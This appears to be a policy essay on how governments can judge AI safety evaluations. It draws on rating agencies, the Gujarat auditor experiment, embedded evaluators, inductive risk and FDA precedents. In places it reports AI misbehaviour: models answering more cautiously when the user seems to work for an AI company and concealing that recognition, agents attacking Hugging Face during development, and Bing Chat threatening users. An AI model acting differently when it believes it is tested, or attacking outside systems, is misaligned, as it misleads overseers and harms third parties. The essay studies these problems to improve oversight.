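Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to rate the bundles' safety. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl explains that if one agency's staff thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for being lax were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

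A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the company could try several evaluators and publish only a pass, even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous and the test caught 60% of them. A model that passed had a 9.5% chance of being dangerous. If a company can try three evaluators, each as good as that test, and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model gets at least one pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). About 157 dangerous models and nearly all 800 safe ones then have at least one pass, and 16.4% of the models with a pass are dangerous. The official should therefore ask how many evaluators the company approached and what happened to the others.

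As in the ratings business, an AI company usually chooses its evaluator and can often pay it. But a pass is worth less to an AI company than an AAA rating was to a bank, which needed the rating to sell its bundles. Scholl criticises a proposal from the non-profit Fathom that would give a developer certified by an IVO partial protection from some lawsuits. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. If a later law required a pass before release, companies would have much more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

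Other differences make AI auditing harder. There are only a few leading developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses much of its work. Bad loans default within a few years, so anyone can eventually count a rating agency's mistakes. An AI evaluator, however, could approve dangerous models for a decade without a visible disaster. A commenter on Scholl's article pointed out that rating agencies could at least read all the loan records, whereas an AI auditor can inspect only part of what happens inside a model.

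Regulators discussed assigning rating agencies to banks at random. Scholl objects that assigning IVOs to developers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. But if developers choose their own IVOs, he expects the IVOs to compete on speed and cost and to apply only the minimum safety rules. His concern about developer choice seems stronger than his objection to random assignment, because a regulator could assign IVOs at random and still reward them for accuracy.

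### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested almost exactly that arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Many factories there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

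1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, such as soot, in their chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspiciously large number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

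This is much better evidence than an analogy, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. It doesn't show that assigning auditors at random would have worked on its own, since the researchers introduced central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. The study also included hundreds of factories and many auditors, while a government might have half a dozen developers to evaluate and not many more evaluators qualified to do it.

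The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. A regulator could instead plant skills in some of the models it gives evaluators, without telling them which ones, and pay more to those who find the skills. There seems to be no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, but their situation is similar enough that a ministry would be wise to try the reform without waiting for such evidence.

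### What access is worth

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator might want this. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can do damage during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo notes that the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether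 it monitors every use of a model, which nobody can discover by questioning the model. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors and has an interest in more such work, but its argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

Most evaluators have had much less access than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited time, information and access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. OpenAI's terms let it withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

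More access wouldn't settle the matter, as Brookings points out in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A passing verdict after six months inside a company is stronger evidence of safety only if that time made the evaluator more likely to find a danger. Reading policies that would look the same whether the model was safe or dangerous wouldn't do that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, so it matters a good deal who picks the employees they meet.

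Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had too much material to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong. Because the investigators admitted this, a lay reader can give their conclusions less weight without understanding the attack.

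Chiodo worries that embedded auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports. Amodei says it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects political and commercial motives to affect what is released.

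A ministry could reduce both problems by having a second group, based outside the company, review the embedded team's findings, and by insisting that a government lawyer with security clearance see every passage the company removes. An official with no technical expertise could also ask the evaluators what they requested and did not get.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, so an evaluator can't show that it has met one. BSA, a software trade association, opposed SB 813 and similarly argued that any verification scheme depends on the quality of the organisations that carry it out. BSA's members have an interest in fewer audits, but the association is right that the state will have to identify good auditors before experts have agreed on what makes an audit good.

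Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing them. In August, Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who logs in from a well-known testing laboratory could see slightly safer behaviour than the public will. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

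Chiodo proposes observing models when they don't detect that they are being watched. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations won't let evaluators anticipate problems. Both can be right, since a ministry needs to know about present behaviour as well as future dangers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that because models can recognise tests, evaluators need deeper access, including access to a model's internal workings. If so, an evaluator with too little access can't be fully competent, however good its staff are.

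Skilled staff are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. By that standard, few non-profits could audit a company with thousands of employees. But the official only needs an answer to the question about biological weapons. A team with virologists and good machine learning engineers might be able to give one, even if it couldn't assess the company's computer security.

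### Government institutes and private verifiers

A government institute has no clients to lose. It may have secret information about weapons that a private firm can't get, and ministers can question its staff at any time. But it may have no more access than other evaluators. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with METR and Apollo, among evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

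An institute's job can also change after an election. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary review of leading models before release. An official who relied on the government's testers in 2024 might have had to find others a year later.

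Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that private verifiers could keep the facts separate from politics. He rightly leaves it to the government to decide how safe a model must be, and licensed verifiers would check whether models met that standard. Private firms can also pay specialists more than most governments do. Scholl doubts that the facts would stay separate, and points out that vaccines are safe but remain a political issue.

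The Gujarat experiment suggests that private evaluators could do the testing while a public body assigns them, pays them and checks a sample of their work. The public body would still need some specialists, but fewer than if it did every test itself. The politicians who oversee it could weaken it, but this would be harder to do quietly if several outside evaluators were publishing reports.

### When nobody has to act on the result

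Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Torchbearer Community reports that its co-founder, Alfour, goes further. He argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops a model because of a test result. The Commerce Department's brief controls on two Anthropic models are a partial exception, because a worry about jailbreaks interrupted their release.

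Making audits compulsory isn't enough to fix this. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, also of CDT, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when only the law makes them undergo an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test their models just for show, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A law could lead to both problems if it required a report without specifying what the evaluator must examine or what happens after a bad result.

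To strengthen audits, the California panel wants the state to be able to revoke an auditor's licence, and to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if the company won't contain it. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could punish factories, which probably helps explain why the factories polluted less.

Critics who say that audits change little are mostly talking about places where the reader of the report has no power to act on it. The official in the invented case could respond to a warning from the laboratory by stopping the release. A legislator who gets the same warning about a model already on sale may first have to pass a law.

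## How should one decide when the evidence stays unreadable?

An official with the power to stop a release still needs to know when to use it. Suppose the company has answered some questions about its test but hasn't said how often the test misses a dangerous model, and the ministry has to reply by Friday. The test can help the official estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, but the official must also decide how high that likelihood has to be to justify stopping the release, and the test has no bearing on that decision.

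### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave this kind of decision to other people. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

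The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The official's company took such a risk on the public's behalf when it wrote "did not reach the threshold".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. If a scientist declared the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict would be wrong for one of these uses, but a doctor and a vet could both use the probability to decide.

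Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 2.6% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2.6%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action require value judgements.

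Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes choices scientists make long before they report anything. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The last time, seven pathologists had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and people may get cancer if that is wrong, while counting every one as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. A minister who received only the final probability would not know that any slides were borderline.

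AI testers face similar choices when a model produces a laboratory protocol that is nearly right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a contest to predict how people's lives turn out. The scores were low, and misinterpreting them could harm people by encouraging bad policies, even though the contest itself involved no policy decisions.

Jeffrey seems to be right that the official should make the final choice, and Douglas that the number already reflects the testers' judgments. The official can ask the testers what the result would have been if they had marked every doubtful answer the other way. If the model would still have passed, the doubtful answers don't matter much.

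A report's format can also force the adviser to make a choice. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by examining how they must communicate their results. For example, if a ministry's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", a virologist whose estimate is 10% has to decide whether that is low, when she should be allowed to write 10%.

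The official should also get the probability, with a range, from the government virologist and not from the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that developers have an incentive to produce low estimates if a decision depends on whether the estimated risk is below a limit. Risk estimates are also unreliable at present.

### The cost of each mistake

With a probability and a rough idea of the harm from each mistake, the official can work out what to do. Suppose, using invented numbers like the earlier probabilities, that releasing a dangerous model does 10 units of harm on average and delaying a safe one does 1. Only the ratio matters. The average of 10 already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outbreak 10,000 times as bad as the delay comes to 10.

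If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a release has an expected cost of 10p and a delay has an expected cost of 1 − p. The release is better if

10p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/11, or 9.1%.

| | Specialist who knows sensitivity is 90% | Official who doesn't know | Specialist who knows sensitivity is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 2.6% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| Expected cost of release | 0.26 | 1.06 | 1.74 |
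| Expected cost of delay | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Better choice | Release | Delay | Delay |

The official should wait, although a specialist who knew that virologists had run the test should release the same model after the same pass.

The calculation also shows that the official doesn't need to know the test's exact sensitivity, only whether it is clearly above 62%. If releasing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as withholding a safe one, a pass justifies release only if the test catches more than 62% of dangerous models. At exactly 62%, 76 of the 200 dangerous models would pass along with 760 safe ones, so 1 in 11 passing models would be dangerous, and releasing a passing model would be as bad on average as withholding it. If releasing a dangerous model were 100 times as bad, the test would have to catch more than 96%.

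The starting chance of danger is the least reliable number. An official who started at 5% instead of 20% would release the model without any test, because 5% is already below the limit. One who started at 50% would wait even after the virologists passed the model, because the chance of danger would still be 9.5%. There is no list of past models from which to calculate the true starting figure, so officials should try several and see whether the decision changes.

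### What it is worth to find out first

The official's third option is to find out who ran the test before deciding. To see how much this helps, suppose virologists test 1,000 models and interns test another 1,000. In the virologists' group 780 models pass, and in the interns' group 920 do, for a total of 1,700.

An official who can't tell the two groups apart delays all 1,700 models. Of these, 1,520 are safe, and each safe model delayed counts as a loss of 1, so the total loss is 1,520, or 0.89 per model. An official who first finds out which group each model is in releases the 780 that passed the virologists' test and delays the other 920. Twenty of the released models are dangerous, at a loss of 10 each, and 760 of the delayed models are safe. The total loss is 200 + 760 = 960, or 0.56 per model.

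Finding out first therefore reduces the loss by 0.33 per model, a third of the loss from delaying a safe one. The official should spend no more than that to get the answer. An email would take far less, and so might a week of a virologist's time.

Information is worth getting only if it could change the decision. If releasing a dangerous model were 4 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the official would accept up to a 20% chance of danger and would release the model regardless of who tested it. If it were 100 times as bad, the official would accept only about a 1% chance and would wait in either case. In this example, learning who ran the test is useful only if the ratio is between 4.75 and 38. An official who thinks an outbreak would be far more than 38 times as bad as a delay should ask for a better test, because more details about this one wouldn't help.

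### A procedure for the official

These points suggest five steps, none of which requires any virology:

1. Name the harm, and say roughly how bad each mistake would be.
2. Ask what result would have changed the company's conclusion.
3. Ask how often the test misses a dangerous model.
4. Find out who could contradict the claim, and whether they have tried.
5. Choose between releasing the model, delaying it, releasing it to a limited group and paying for a further check.

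The official should take the first step before seeing the result. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to AI agents, points out that a company could choose costs or margins that favour approval. Writing them down beforehand guards against this and protects an official whose minister has already promised the company a quick answer.

If the company can't name any result that would have changed its conclusion, it would have called a dangerous model safe as readily as a safe one, so the official has learned nothing about the model. On the rewritten page, the company named such a result, a score of 50%.

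The company may say that it doesn't know how often its test misses. That is often true, but then the official can't assume that the figure is above 62%. The official could ask for a trial with planted skills, like the one on the rewritten page.

The fourth step concerns whether people outside the company were able, as well as willing, to contradict it. Their silence means little if none of them has had both access to the model and the right to publish.

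Suppose the ministry could limit the release to approved laboratories. This might reduce the loss from a dangerous model from 10 to 2, because few people could misuse it, but limiting a safe model would forgo some of its benefit, a loss of 0.4. At the official's 10.6% chance of danger, the expected loss is 0.57, compared with 0.89 for a delay. A limited release would be the best of the three choices whenever the chance of danger was between 4.8% and 23.1%. It also makes the email less useful, because the official already has a reasonable choice without it. Learning who ran the test would now reduce the expected loss by only about 0.08.

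The Commerce Department chose a limited release when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5. This works only if the company can keep other people out and somebody can withdraw the model later. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A limited release of such a model may soon become a full one.

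A delay should also have a purpose and an end date. If nobody runs a test or answers a question during the three months, the official will face the same choice at the end with no more information.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar chain to show where evidence stops and assumption begins. It runs from the risk to the test, the evidence, the scope of the claim and then the decision. The paper says that only research can show whether the chain improves practice, and the same is true of these five steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that guidance on getting from risk analysis to a safety case is still underdeveloped, so officials won't find an established method.

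### Acting early or waiting

Legislators risk the same two mistakes when they write general rules, often before anyone has built the models the rules will cover. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Rules that come too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and do not recommend a policy for resolving it.

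In 2024, many people argued for waiting. Governor Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't act on speculative estimates. They said nobody can give a meaningful probability for a disaster caused by human-level AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. Their objection also applies to the invented 20% in the official's example.

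Caution can also do harm. A model that a ministry delays might have helped someone develop a vaccine, and the people who would have received it sooner don't know that they lost anything. Jeffrey discusses the minimax rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An official who applied the simplest form of the rule would compare a worst outcome of 10 for a release with 1 for a delay, and would delay every model, however good the tests were. Jeffrey calls the rule a "counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever we choose. But he admits that extreme caution is sometimes wise, and that he has no account of when.

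*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting for better evidence before acting. The tobacco industry, for example, spent years calling for more research before governments acted. The paper accepts that policy needs evidence, but argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also know less about effects that are hard to measure. A good record can hide a serious fault, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

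Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They think a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because such rules produce evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

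The invented numbers from the original example show why evidence is so valuable. A ministry that delayed all 1,000 models would lose 800, and one that released them all would lose 2,000. A ministry that released only the models that passed the virologists' test would lose 240, which is 200 from the 20 dangerous models that passed and 40 from the safe models that failed. Giving every model a test like this would be better than either blanket policy, unless the testing itself added more than 560 to the loss.

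One objection to the rules that Casper and colleagues propose is that disclosure would lead to stricter regulation later. They reply, convincingly, that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. Another objection is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, but this is less convincing for small companies, which have made no such promises. Producing documents can also become an end in itself, as it did with the Nimrod safety case.

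The two sides are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others, which called for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They also complain that five of its seventeen authors had business ties that the article didn't disclose. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, counts simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. It also recommends policies that generate evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster.

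The remaining dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it forbids something, which is also what the official must decide. A single standard for every risk seems wrong. Releasing the model and watching what happens makes sense if a mistake would be easy to reverse. But if a mistake would be permanent and very harmful, a fairly small chance of danger is enough to justify waiting, because demanding proof of danger would mean accepting the harm first.

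### Who has to prove what

If a question stays unsettled, the side with the burden of proof loses, just as it does when experts are divided. If the ministry had that burden, a company whose interns had run the test would have a strong incentive not to disclose that fact.

If companies have to show that their models are safe enough, a company that used virologists gains by saying so, because the official's estimate then falls to 2.6%. If every company with a good test would answer the email, a company that refuses probably has a poor one, and the official should raise the estimate towards 17.4%. The company can also supply the facts more easily than anyone else, and it will profit from the release. For a model that might help with weapons, these are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company.

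The company shouldn't have to prove that its product could never cause harm, because nobody could do that. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests matching the evidence required to the product's purpose and the ways it could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task needs less testing than an AI adviser that someone will consult for years. Developers can try reversible safeguards while researchers collect better evidence.

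The burden of proof should also shift to the ministry once the company has met conditions that the ministry set in advance and a capable outsider has tried and failed to contradict the company. The ministry should then have to name a specific gap before delaying any longer. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with that company, as calling a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green was describing companies that demand proof of harm, but a ministry that demanded proof of safety could delay a model for just as long.

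### What drug regulators do

American drug law shows how much the default matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The following year, Congress changed the law so that a company had to show that its drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

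For difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists. The company and FDA staff present their analyses, usually in public, and the members vote on written questions. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2015 the agency departed from its committees' advice about a fifth of the time, usually by being stricter.

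The FDA was more lenient in 2021. Biogen had run two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and stopped both early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds. It reasoned that the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which was reasonably likely to help patients, and that Biogen could run another trial afterwards. Three committee members resigned. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, before that trial had produced results.

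The FDA was entitled to decide that patients with a fatal disease should be able to take a bigger risk. But the approval also depended on a scientific question, whether removing amyloid was likely to help, and the FDA hadn't asked the committee to vote on it. An official who wants to approve something for a new reason should ask the advisers about that reason first.

Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary and a former state governor, is a better comparison for the official than the FDA's leaders, who are usually doctors. In 2011 the FDA concluded that girls of any age could safely buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Sebelius overruled it, saying that the company's data didn't cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant. In 2013 a federal judge called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions.

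How much evidence is enough depends partly on values, as Rudner argued, so a health secretary may sometimes demand more than her scientists do. But Sebelius would have been more credible if she had said beforehand what data would satisfy her and applied the same standard to other over-the-counter medicines.

Mills argues in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy* that scientific evidence alone can't determine policy. A decision to build a nuclear power station needs nuclear physicists, but also engineers, lawyers, economists, elected officials and people who live nearby. On this view, an official who overrules a committee isn't necessarily rejecting science.

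A ministry could set up a similar committee for AI models, with some closed sessions to protect details that would help an attacker. The ministry would ask the virologists and machine learning specialists to vote on a question such as "Does this test catch at least 62% of dangerous models?" rather than on whether to release the model. An official who decided against the vote would have to state in writing whether they disagreed about the test, how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before the test, or how bad a mistake would be. Of these, the official is as well placed as the committee to judge only how bad a mistake would be.
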